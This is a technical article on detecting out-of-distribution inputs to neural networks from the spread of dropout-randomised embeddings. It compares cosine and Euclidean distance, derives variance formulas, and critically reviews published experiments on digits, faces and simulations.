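# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the spread of randomised embeddings

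## Unfamiliar inputs, final-layer scores and randomised embeddings

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a trained neural network in use receives an input that does not come from the kind of data it was trained on. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may receive a letter or a picture of a shoe, and a malware scanner may receive a program from a family that appeared after its training examples were collected. Inputs that do come from the same kind of data as the training examples are called in-distribution (ID). According to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the task's name comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

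Nearly every detector computes a score from the network's response to an input and compares it with a threshold. The score usually comes from the network's last layer. In a smaller body of work, researchers also use the network's internal representation of the input. They randomly disturb this representation several times and measure how far apart the results lie. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) added a measure of this kind, based on the angles between the disturbed vectors, to three standard last-layer scores and reported better detection for images, text and malware. It is less clear what this spread measures and how much it adds to stronger detectors.

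### Why a classifier answers anyway

A network with $N$ layers computes $x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i)$, starting from the input $x_1$. The vector of activations that a given layer produces is that layer's embedding of the input. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

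These probabilities always add up to one over the classes the designers chose. A digit classifier has no output for "shoe", so when it is given an image of a shoe, it has to divide all the probability among the ten digits.

Classifiers often give one class a much higher probability than the others even when the input is unfamiliar. This is partly because softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of 3 makes one class about 20 times as probable as another. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%.

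*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks can become arbitrarily close to certain on unfamiliar inputs. These networks are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$, and they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, $Vx + a$. If almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside one region. There the gaps between the logits grow with $\alpha$, and the probability of the leading class tends to 1, provided no two rows of $V$ are identical.

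Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. But a detector that uses only the classifier's output cannot catch the inputs that the theorem does cover. Changing the network's design can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

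### Scoring inputs and grading the scores

A detector consists of a score $s(x)$, higher for more unusual inputs, and a threshold $c$; it flags $x$ when $s(x) > c$. The simplest score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability, $-\max_k p_k$, which needs only one pass through the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that this works better than the 91% figure suggests, because a detector only needs to rank unusual inputs above familiar ones. When they gave the MNIST classifier typeface letters from a collection called notMNIST, its top probability averaged 92%, which is useless as a measure of confidence. But real digits tended to get even higher top probabilities, so the ranking separated the two groups fairly well.

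They graded rankings by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The notMNIST test gave 0.85. Accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of inputs are OOD.

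The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. FPR95 is the share of negatives wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Swapping the positive class doesn't change the AUROC, provided the sign of the score is also flipped, but it can change FPR95 greatly. Suppose 90% of OOD inputs score higher than every ID input, and the other 10% score lower than every ID input. The AUROC is then 0.9. If ID is the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts the low-scoring OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. If OOD is the positive class, catching 95% of OOD inputs requires flagging every ID input, so FPR95 is 100%.

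Results also depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. Separating images of digits from images of shoes, for example, is a fairly easy test. Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, are harder to detect. They include new classes of similar images. In an early example from text, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on the Wall Street Journal and tested whether its top probability could be used to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose. The tagger's top probability on weblogs averaged 93%.

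### Dropout as a way of sampling networks

High uncertainty about an input can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, the best possible forecast of a fair coin is 50–50, however many flips have been recorded. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data, and more data would reduce it. Unfamiliar inputs should mostly raise epistemic uncertainty. However, *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) warns against treating unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty as the same thing, because a network may handle some OOD inputs well, and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should then stay low.

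In Bayesian terms, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights. Many settings of the weights $\omega$ may fit the training data $D$, and the posterior distribution $p(\omega \mid D)$ gives each its plausibility. For a network of useful size nobody can compute this distribution exactly. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a cheap substitute. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, afresh for each example, to discourage overfitting; engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing the matching column of the next layer's weight matrix, so each pass with dropout uses a random matrix

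$$W_i = M_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i),$$

where $M_i$ holds the learned weights and $p_i$ is the probability of keeping a unit. These matrices define a distribution $q(\omega)$. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay, in effect, brings $q$ as close as it can to the posterior of a particular probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. On this reading, a user who leaves dropout on and runs the same input $T$ times gets predictions from $T$ plausible networks.

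They illustrated the idea by rotating a digit 1 through 12 images and running 100 passes on each. As the digit rotated, the network classified it as 1, then 5, then 7. Around the middle of the rotation, the softmax outputs of individual passes could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, a warning sign that would not have been visible from a single pass. Ten passes can give a reasonable estimate; Nguyen and colleagues used 32.

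The approximation is crude. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, mapped the uncertainty of an MNIST network and found holes where the images were nonsense but every pass still gave the same confident prediction. They attributed the holes to dropout exploring the neighbourhood of one good setting of the weights and missing the others. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) repeats an older objection by Osband that dropout approximates risk, meaning randomness in outcomes, rather than uncertainty. The worry is that an engineer fixes the dropout rate by hand, so the scatter need not shrink as data accumulate. Both objections count against reading the scatter as a true posterior, but experiments could still show that it is a useful signal.

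### The three final-layer features

Let $p^{(t)}$ be the class probabilities from pass $t$, and $\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p^{(t)}$ their average. Nguyen and colleagues took three numbers from these as their baseline:

- maximum softmax probability, $\max_c \bar p_c$;
- predictive entropy, $H[p(y|x)] = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$, which measures total uncertainty;
- mutual information, $I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H[p^{(t)}]$, the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the sampled predictions.

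Mutual information estimates how much knowing the true label would reduce uncertainty about the weights, which isolates the epistemic part. It is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes. With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy can reach at most $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If every pass returns (0.5, 0.5), the mean and each pass all have entropy 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. If half the passes return (0.99, 0.01) and the other half (0.01, 0.99), the mean is again (0.5, 0.5), so the maximum softmax probability and the predictive entropy are the same as before. But each pass now has an entropy of only 0.056, and the mutual information rises to 0.637 because the sampled networks make confident predictions for different classes.

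Smith and Gal produced both situations with real networks by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging their pixels gives images unlike any digit, while moving between them in the compressed space of an autoencoder gives plausible but ambiguous digits. Entropy rose in both cases, but mutual information peaked only for the pixel blends. The gap between the two measures was much wider on photographs of cats and dogs that an attack had subtly altered to cause errors. Against one attack, with the altered images as the positive class, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.73. The entropy of the same dropout network reached only 0.07, because the network was more confident about the altered images than about the natural ones.

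Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so all three features can miss the same unfamiliar input. If every pass returns (0.99, 0.01), the input looks familiar by all three. Further summaries of the same probabilities may not help much. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), mutual information and the standard deviation of the predicted probability ranked test samples similarly for Bayesian networks and ensembles, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. One reason, which Smith and Gal had already given, is that the variance of the softmax outputs is proportional to the leading term in the series expansion of mutual information. A feature that adds information probably has to come from elsewhere in the network.

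### Three ways to randomise an embedding

The same passes that produce $T$ predictions also produce $T$ vectors at every hidden layer after the first dropout layer. The set of vectors a layer produces for one input is a randomised embedding, and its spread measures how far apart the vectors are. The hypothesis is that unfamiliar inputs have a larger spread than familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured spread by the largest cosine distance between any two of the vectors, because they found that Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' length.

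Dropout training gives a plausible reason why randomised passes would disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. It penalises the network when its thinned versions get a training example wrong, so they learn to agree on examples of that kind, but nothing comparable makes them agree on other inputs. The argument is weaker for hidden layers than for the output, since the penalty acts on the prediction and affects the embeddings only indirectly. Nguyen and colleagues make use of one weakness of dropout, which is that all the samples come from the surroundings of a single trained network. Its embeddings in different passes should therefore be meaningfully related, whereas nothing would make two separately trained networks use the same coordinate for the same feature.

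Dropout is only one source of randomness, and the alternatives do not all test the same part of the network. Adding noise to a layer's activations tests the layers after it. Their weights are sensitive around that input if a small disturbance grows, rather than fades, as it passes through them. The earlier layers only determine the activations to which the noise is added, and noise added to an embedding and measured there tests no weights. The Bayesian reading covers some of these alternatives. Gal and Ghahramani extend their result to noise that multiplies the activations, but they do not name fixed-size additive noise among the variants.

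Random projection, by contrast, runs the network once, without disturbing it, and then multiplies the finished embedding $h$ by randomly drawn vectors or matrices. The spread of the results depends only on $h$ and on how the projections are drawn, so any two inputs with the same $h$ give the same distribution of results, however different the inputs were. Random projection therefore cannot provide evidence about how tightly the training data constrained the weights. It may still bring out something useful in $h$, or reduce the computation needed to compare $h$ with stored training embeddings. Postels and colleagues mention it as an aid to nearest-neighbour search, but add that dense projections discard the translation invariance that convolutional networks build into their embeddings.

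### What hidden layers may keep

A network's output lacks some of the information in its earlier layers. For example, adding 10 to every logit changes the logit vector (10, 0) to (20, 10), which points in a different direction, but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Less trivial losses occur throughout the network. Postels and colleagues state that, in a network without randomness, the entropy of the successive hidden embeddings $z_0, \dots, z_{L-2}$ can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, so that $H(x) \ge H(z_0) \ge \dots \ge H(z_{L-2})$. A later layer therefore cannot restore a distinction that an earlier one erased.

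Classifiers can learn to discard features that don't help predict the label. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) considers a task with two features, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second feature, so it gives the same output for (1, 1000), which is hundreds of standard deviations from anything in training, as for (1, 0). Whether this is a fault depends on what the second feature represents. An extreme medical measurement should prompt someone to look at the patient, but the classifier is right to ignore the feature if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

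They call the general problem feature collapse, which means that the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same embeddings as familiar ones. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that complete collapse makes detection from high-level embeddings impossible. One remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits each layer's weights during training so that the layer cannot stretch distances without bound. An upper limit on stretching does not by itself prevent collapse, because a function that sends every input to the same point satisfies any such limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed a penalty that also discouraged too little sensitivity, and they describe their explanation of why it worked as speculative.

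Whether randomised embeddings can separate two inputs also depends on the source of the randomness. Suppose a unit adds two activations, each with weight 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give 2, so neither projecting that sum nor adding noise to it can separate them. If each activation is instead dropped half the time, (1, 1) gives 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, a variance of 0.5, while (2, 0) gives 0 or 2, a variance of 1. Dropout can therefore expose a difference that the sum had cancelled out, though nothing in the example makes (2, 0) the less familiar pair. It cannot expose a feature with zero weight, as in the case of (1, 1000), because the weight is still zero in every thinned network.

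Earlier layers have had less opportunity to discard information. Postels and colleagues found in 2020 that detectors built on shallow layers label more new data as OOD, while deeper layers behave more like established measures of epistemic uncertainty. In later work with larger image models, hidden layers have been useful mainly as a supplement to the final layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested layers one at a time and found that a single intermediate layer brought at best marginal and inconsistent gains over the final one. Combining layers seems to work better. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), adding intermediate layers to the final one raised the AUROC on every dataset. Images of textures and corrupted photographs separated best in earlier layers, and some other datasets did so at the end of the network. The gain also depended on the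 detector. A nearest-neighbour detector improved substantially with the extra layers, but another strong baseline, RMDS, did not.

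## Mathematical analysis of spread under dropout and noise

When dropout acts on the inputs of a single linear layer, the variance of the layer's outputs has an exact formula that depends on the weights and the incoming activations, but not directly on the training data. An unfamiliar input that produces small activations can therefore have less spread than a familiar one, depending on the choice of distance.

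### The variance of one output

Suppose a layer with weights $W_{ij}$ and biases $b_j$ receives the activations $x_i$. Dropout multiplies each activation by a random switch $D_i$, which equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so output $j$ is

$$y_j = \sum_i D_i W_{ij} x_i + b_j .$$

Since $D_i^2 = D_i$, each switch has variance $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The bias is constant and adds no variance. The switches are independent, so the variances of the terms add up, and the constant factor in each term comes out squared. Nguyen and colleagues give the result in their appendix:

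$$\mathrm{Var}(y_j) = p(1-p)\sum_i (W_{ij}x_i)^2 .$$

The variance sums the squares of the contributions, so contributions that cancel in the output still add to the variance. If two units contribute 10 and −10, the output without dropout equals the bias, but with dropout at $p = 0.5$ the variance is $0.25 \times 200 = 50$.

Most software also divides the surviving activations by $p$, which keeps the average input to the next layer the same whether dropout is on or off. This divides the variance by $p^2$:

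$$\mathrm{Var}(y_j) = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i (W_{ij}x_i)^2 .$$

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) defines dropout this way. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the formula also holds for noise other than on–off switches, such as the Gaussian multipliers in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), which have mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$.

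Nguyen and colleagues dropped each unit with probability 0.1, so $p = 0.9$. The factor in front of the sum is therefore 0.09 without rescaling and about 0.11 with it. Within one layer, rescaling changes every input's variance by the same proportion, so it cannot change which inputs look unusual. The size of the activations can change this, because doubling every $x_i$ quadruples the variance whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

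The same holds for squared distances between passes. If $y$ and $y'$ are the output vectors of two independent passes, their difference has mean zero and twice the variance in each coordinate, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-y'\|^2 = 2\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(y_j).$$

Doubling the activations thus doubles the typical Euclidean distance between passes.

### How training affects the variance

Spread can indicate unfamiliarity only if training shapes the weights so that familiar inputs produce less of it. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) argue in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* that training does this, because a network trained with noise learns to compensate for the noise only on its training data.

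They illustrated this with a network that learned a noisy sine curve for inputs between 0 and 20. It had three hidden layers of 100 units, with a tenth of the units dropped before the last layer. The standard deviation of the predictions grew outside the training range, as expected. But because only a linear layer followed the dropout, the variance formula is exact here, and the growth must come from larger weighted activations outside the range. The standard deviation could therefore have been computed from one ordinary pass.

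Classifiers may not behave like this. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues approximate the extra training loss that dropout causes as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_n q_n(1-q_n)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_n),$$

where $q_n$ is the predicted probability for training example $n$ and $z_n$ is its logit. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when $q = 0.5$ but 0.0099 when $q = 0.99$, so the same variance costs about 25 times less when the classifier is confident. Training therefore puts little pressure on the logit variance of familiar inputs that the classifier already gets right with high confidence.

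The penalty is also zero for any feature that is inactive in a given example. Wager and colleagues conclude that dropout lets rare but useful features keep large weights. So even with dropout training, an unfamiliar input could have a very large variance if it activates several rare features at once, or a small one if it activates hardly any features.

Wager and colleagues found this approximation accurate for most of a training run on newsgroup messages, but less accurate as the model became highly confident. It tends to understate the penalty for very confident predictions. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) concludes that an approximation behind recent accounts of dropout as an added penalty does not apply in general.

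### Small noise and local sensitivity

Additive noise needs a different calculation, because its size does not depend on the activations. Let $h$ be an embedding, let $f$ be the part of the network after it, and let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with independent coordinates of variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is small, $f$ is nearly linear over the range it covers:

$$f(h+\varepsilon) \approx f(h) + J\varepsilon, \qquad J_{kj} = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_j}.$$

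The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian, which holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every coordinate of $h$. Since $f(h)$ is constant, only $J\varepsilon$ varies, and its covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[J\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top J^\top] = J(\sigma^2 I)J^\top = \sigma^2 JJ^\top .$$

The diagonal sums to the total variance, $\sigma^2\sum_{k,j}J_{kj}^2$. A large total spread therefore means high local sensitivity, with small changes in $h$ causing large changes in the output. The BLOOD detector scores inputs by the size of such Jacobians between layers. The approximation is old, and *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) notes that it is known as error propagation and, in statistics, as the delta method.

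The Jacobian of a linear layer is its weight matrix, which is the same for every input. For a linear model with weights $\beta$, Wager and colleagues derive a noise variance of $\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$, which does not depend on the input. The variance caused by additive noise can therefore distinguish inputs only if the noise passes through nonlinear units.

A ReLU unit passes noise on unchanged when its input is well above zero and blocks it when its input is well below zero. The linear approximation is accurate in both cases but inaccurate near zero. At an input of exactly zero, the unit passes on about 34% of the variance, whereas the linear formula gives all or none of it, depending on whether one uses the slope above or below zero.

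The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each flat-sided region of the input space. This limits what we can learn from local sensitivity about inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues studied what happens when an input is scaled by an ever larger factor. The input eventually stays in one region, so the variance caused by adding small noise to it stops changing, however far it moves from the training data.

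Dropout is usually not a small disturbance, so the linear formula can be badly wrong for it. Suppose a ReLU unit computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1.5)$, where both activations are 1 before dropout. Dropout independently sets each activation to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their sum is then 0, 2, 2 or 4 in the four equally likely cases, and the output is 0, 0.5, 0.5 or 2.5, with a variance of 0.92. Linearising around the average input gives a variance of 2.

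Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, give a more direct reason to use sensitivity as a measure of uncertainty. They added Gaussian noise or dropout to networks only at test time, so their method does not rely on the network having learned to compensate for it. Let $Z$ be the disturbed prediction, $Y$ the true value and $C = |\mathbb{E}[Z]-Y|$ the error of the average prediction. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

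$$P(|Z-Y|\ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{(t-C)^2} \quad \text{for } t > C.$$

The bound is useful only if the average prediction is accurate. If $C = 5$ and the variance is 0.01, it limits the chance of an error above 6 to 1%, but it does not rule out an error of 5. A network that is consistently wrong can therefore have a low variance and a large error. $C$ is unknown in practice, so Mi and colleagues use the variance alone and require that the disturbance barely affects accuracy. In their super-resolution tests, in which a network reconstructs a detailed image from a coarse one, dropout at two of the intermediate layers raised the error very little, and the variance there correlated strongly with the actual error. These tests concern errors in regression and do not show whether sensitivity is higher on OOD inputs.

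### From face quality to the choice of distance

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, used the spread of dropout embeddings for a related task, which was to judge whether a photograph of a face is good enough for a recognition system. They ran each image through the face recognition model $m = 100$ times with dropout and computed

$$q = 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(-\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}\|x_i-x_j\|\right),$$

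where $x_i$ is the embedding from pass $i$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the quantity in brackets is almost exactly the negative mean distance. If all the embeddings coincide, the quality is 1. If the mean distance is 1, the quality is about 0.54, and it approaches zero as the distance grows.

They tested the score on Adience and LFW, two collections of face photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions, by discarding the lowest-scoring images and measuring recognition errors on the rest. The score beat six other quality measures in nearly all cases when the same model, either FaceNet or ArcFace, was used both to score the images and to recognise the faces. For this version, they applied dropout only between the last two layers to avoid running the whole network 100 times.

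Terhörst and colleagues justify the Euclidean distance by Gal and Ghahramani's result that dropout approximates a Gaussian process. That result concerns the distribution of the outputs, and it does not single out a distance for comparing them. Nguyen and colleagues object that Euclidean distance mixes two things. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, then

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\|u\|\|v\|\cos\theta = \big(\|u\|-\|v\|\big)^2 + 2\|u\|\|v\|(1-\cos\theta).$$

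The last term contains the cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, multiplied by the two norms. Vectors with large norms can therefore be far apart even if they point in almost the same direction.

Suppose that two passes on an ID input give (4, 3) and (3, 4), while two passes on an OOD input give (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Input | Norm of each vector | Angle | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
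| ID | 5 | 16° | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| OOD | 1 | 53° | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The familiar input looks more unusual than the unfamiliar one under Euclidean distance, but cosine distance corrects this. Scaling every vector to unit length before taking the Euclidean distance would also solve the problem, because the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors is twice their cosine distance.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that dropout spread measures epistemic uncertainty, whereas poor image quality is inherently an aleatoric problem. Neither objection refutes the face results, which show how well the score picked out images that cause recognition errors. The norm may even be useful for faces. According to *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026), state-of-the-art face recognition models typically use training losses that tie an embedding's norm to image quality. *ViTNT-FIQA* (2026) still uses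 Euclidean distances to assess face image quality, measuring them between the embeddings of image patches in successive blocks of a transformer.

Cosine distance can still depend on the norm of an embedding. Suppose noise moves the second coordinate by 0.5 in either direction. An embedding of (5, 0) becomes (5, 0.5) or (5, −0.5), and the cosine distance between these is 0.02. An embedding of (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5) or (1, −0.5), and the cosine distance is 0.40. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases. Scaling all the vectors by the same positive factor leaves cosine distance unchanged, but if the noise stays the same size, a smaller embedding has a larger angular spread.

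Cosine spread ignores proportional growth in the embeddings, which can also be a disadvantage. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every embedding by 10 for any fixed choice of dropped units. The Euclidean spread therefore becomes ten times as large, but the cosine spread does not change, even if the scaled input is very unlike the training data.

### The test on digits and letters

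Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on LeNet5, a small convolutional network, with dropout before each layer. They trained it on MNIST digits and used the notMNIST letters as OOD inputs. For each image, they took the largest distance between any two of its last-layer embeddings and plotted histograms of these distances for the two datasets.

| Training | Distance | Test accuracy on digits | Approximate scale of the plot | OOD spread compared with ID |
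|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | Euclidean | 98.85% | 0 to 100 | Smaller |
| 100 epochs | Euclidean | 98.82% | 0 to 4,000 | Larger, with much overlap |
| 100 epochs, spectral normalisation | Euclidean | 99.27% | 20 to 60 | Smaller |
| 10 epochs | Cosine | 98.85% | 0 to 2 | Larger |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy had levelled off, yet the letters had less Euclidean spread than the digits. This is the opposite of what the face-quality method assumes. With cosine distance, the letters had more spread than the digits, and the two groups were better separated.

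The order of the Euclidean spreads changed with further training, which makes them hard to use for detection. Had the order stayed reversed, a detector could have flagged small values instead of large ones. But after 100 epochs the letters tended to have the larger Euclidean spread, so a rule chosen at 10 epochs would have tended to flag the digits instead. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the change to excessive training and probable overfitting. The accuracies differ by only 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, which is weak evidence for this explanation. The distances also grew from tens to thousands, but uniform growth would not have changed the order.

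Spectral normalisation kept the distances small after 100 epochs, but the letters again had less spread than the digits. The variance formula suggests this happened because spectral normalisation controls the weights, while the spread still depends on the activations. If a layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$, then changing its dropout switches from $D$ to $D'$ moves the output by at most $L$ times the norm of $(D-D')x$, the vector of activations that were switched. This limit grows with the activations, so inputs with smaller activations can have less spread.

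The better evidence for cosine distance comes from Nguyen and colleagues' plots of the spread against the average norm of the last-layer embeddings. The Euclidean spread rose with the norm in nearly the same way for digits and letters, so it added little to the norm, which takes only one pass to compute. The cosine spread followed different patterns for the two groups, which suggests that the norm alone does not explain the difference in angular spread.

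An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input without labels, showed a similar pattern. Its encoder had six layers, and dropout was the corruption that the network had to undo. The digits again had the smaller cosine spread, but the separation was weaker than in the classifier.

These demonstrations use one pair of datasets. The histograms show cosine distance only for the 10-epoch network, so they do not establish that the cosine order holds after the longer training that reversed the Euclidean order. Nguyen and colleagues' detection experiments did use a 100-epoch network with cosine features.

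### Noise carried over from earlier layers

With dropout before every layer, the activations that reach a later layer are already random. If a switch $D$ multiplies a random activation $X$ that is independent of it, the variance has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(DX) = \mathbb{E}[X]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathbb{E}[D]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(D)\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Only the first part remains when the activation is fixed. Suppose dropout drops half the units and doubles the rest, so that $D$ has mean 1 and variance 1. A fixed activation of 2 then has a variance of 4 after dropout. If the activation instead has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 from earlier layers, the variance after dropout is $4+1+1=6$.

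Nguyen and colleagues simulated the effect in a two-layer ReLU network with random weights and recorded the norm of the second layer's embedding.

| Where dropout acts | Mean norm | Variance of the norm | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 599.7 | 3328.0 | 9.6% |
| Second layer only | 606.1 | 3124.0 | 9.2% |
| Both layers | 501.0 | 4526.2 | 13.4% |

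The variance of the norm was thus about 45% higher with dropout in both layers than with dropout in the second layer alone. The relative figures in the last column, which follow from the other two columns, are close to what two independent disturbances would produce, since $\sqrt{9.6^2+9.2^2} \approx 13.3$.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this build-up can explain why Euclidean distance fails, since the noise in the norm dilutes the distance at the layer of interest. The simulation supports the claim that noise builds up in the norm, but it contains no familiar or unfamiliar inputs, so it does not show that the extra noise would make the two groups harder to separate. The variance also does not have to grow with depth. In a small network that Postels and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs in their 2019 work, the variance shrank through successive convolution and ReLU layers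 unless further dropout layers renewed it.

### What softmax discards

Nguyen and colleagues' formal argument for cosine distance starts from the fact that softmax solves an optimisation problem. Given the logits $z$, it picks the probability vector $y$ that maximises

$$z^\top y + H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_k y_k\log y_k .$$

The first term is largest when all the probability is on the largest logit, and the entropy $H(y)$ is largest when the probability is spread evenly. Setting the derivative with respect to $y_k$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives $z_k-\log y_k-1-\lambda=0$. So $y_k$ is proportional to $e^{z_k}$, and the solution is softmax.

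Dividing the logits by a temperature $\alpha$ has the same effect as giving the entropy a weight of $\alpha$. Scaling up the logits is like lowering the temperature, so it moves probability towards the largest logit without changing the vector's direction. For example, the logits (1, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.73, while (5, 0) gives it 0.99. Scaling changes the probabilities unless all the logits are equal.

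Nguyen and colleagues also describe softmax as unaffected by arbitrary translations of the logits, but they prove this only for adding the same constant to every logit. If the logits are (0, 0), adding 5 to only the first changes the probabilities from 50% each to about 99% and 1%.

Mutual information uses only the probabilities, so it can be zero when the cosine distance is not, and vice versa. If two passes give logits of (10, 0) and (20, 10), their probabilities are identical and the mutual information is zero, but the cosine distance is 0.11. If they give (1, 0) and (5, 0), the cosine distance is zero, but the mutual information is about 0.09.

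This proves that cosine spread is not a function of the three final-layer features. The theorem assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so it does not show that OOD inputs must have greater angular spread. Some of the additional information could also be irrelevant. The training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so a shift shared by all the logits does not affect the loss and need not be meaningful. Nguyen and colleagues took a spread feature from every layer, but the argument does not apply directly to hidden layers, which have no softmax after them.

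### The largest distance and the number of passes

The largest distance between two passes can only stay the same or rise when another pass is added, unlike the near-average that Terhörst and colleagues used. Increasing the number of passes from 32 to 100 raises the number of pairs from 496 to 4,950, so two embeddings have many more chances to land far apart.

For a single normally distributed output with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum distance between any two values is about $1.13\sigma$ for 2 passes, $3.08\sigma$ for 10 and $5.02\sigma$ for 100. The expected mean distance over all pairs stays at about $1.13\sigma$. A threshold for the maximum therefore only makes sense for a fixed number of passes. With dropout, the maximum is bounded because a network has finitely many combinations of dropped units. Cosine distance is also bounded, since it cannot exceed 2.

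The maximum also depends heavily on rare passes. This matters for cosine distance when an embedding is close to zero, since a zero vector has no direction. Nguyen and colleagues added $10^{-6}$ to the embeddings to avoid numerical errors, which makes a zero vector point equally along every coordinate. In a layer of 100 units, the resulting vector has a cosine distance of 0.9 from an embedding with a single active unit. A single pass in which every unit outputs zero could therefore determine the score.

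### Correlations in a simulation

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether cosine spread overlaps with the usual features by simulating the last-layer embeddings of repeated passes as random matrices with correlated coordinates. They averaged the correlations between the measures over 1,000 repetitions.

| | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Maximum softmax probability | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
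| Largest cosine distance | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Largest Euclidean distance | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

Cosine spread is nearly uncorrelated with the three final-layer features, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it adds information these older features lack. Euclidean spread overlaps more with mutual information and the norm, which fits their objection to it. But a low correlation only rules out a strong linear relationship. It does not show that a feature is useful, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with all three features and would not help detect out-of-distribution inputs.

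Random matrices may also be a poor model of a trained classifier. In the simulation, mutual information tended to fall as predictive entropy rose (correlation −0.31), but both increased when Smith and Gal blended the pixels of two real digits.

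## Mathematical analysis of spread across random projections

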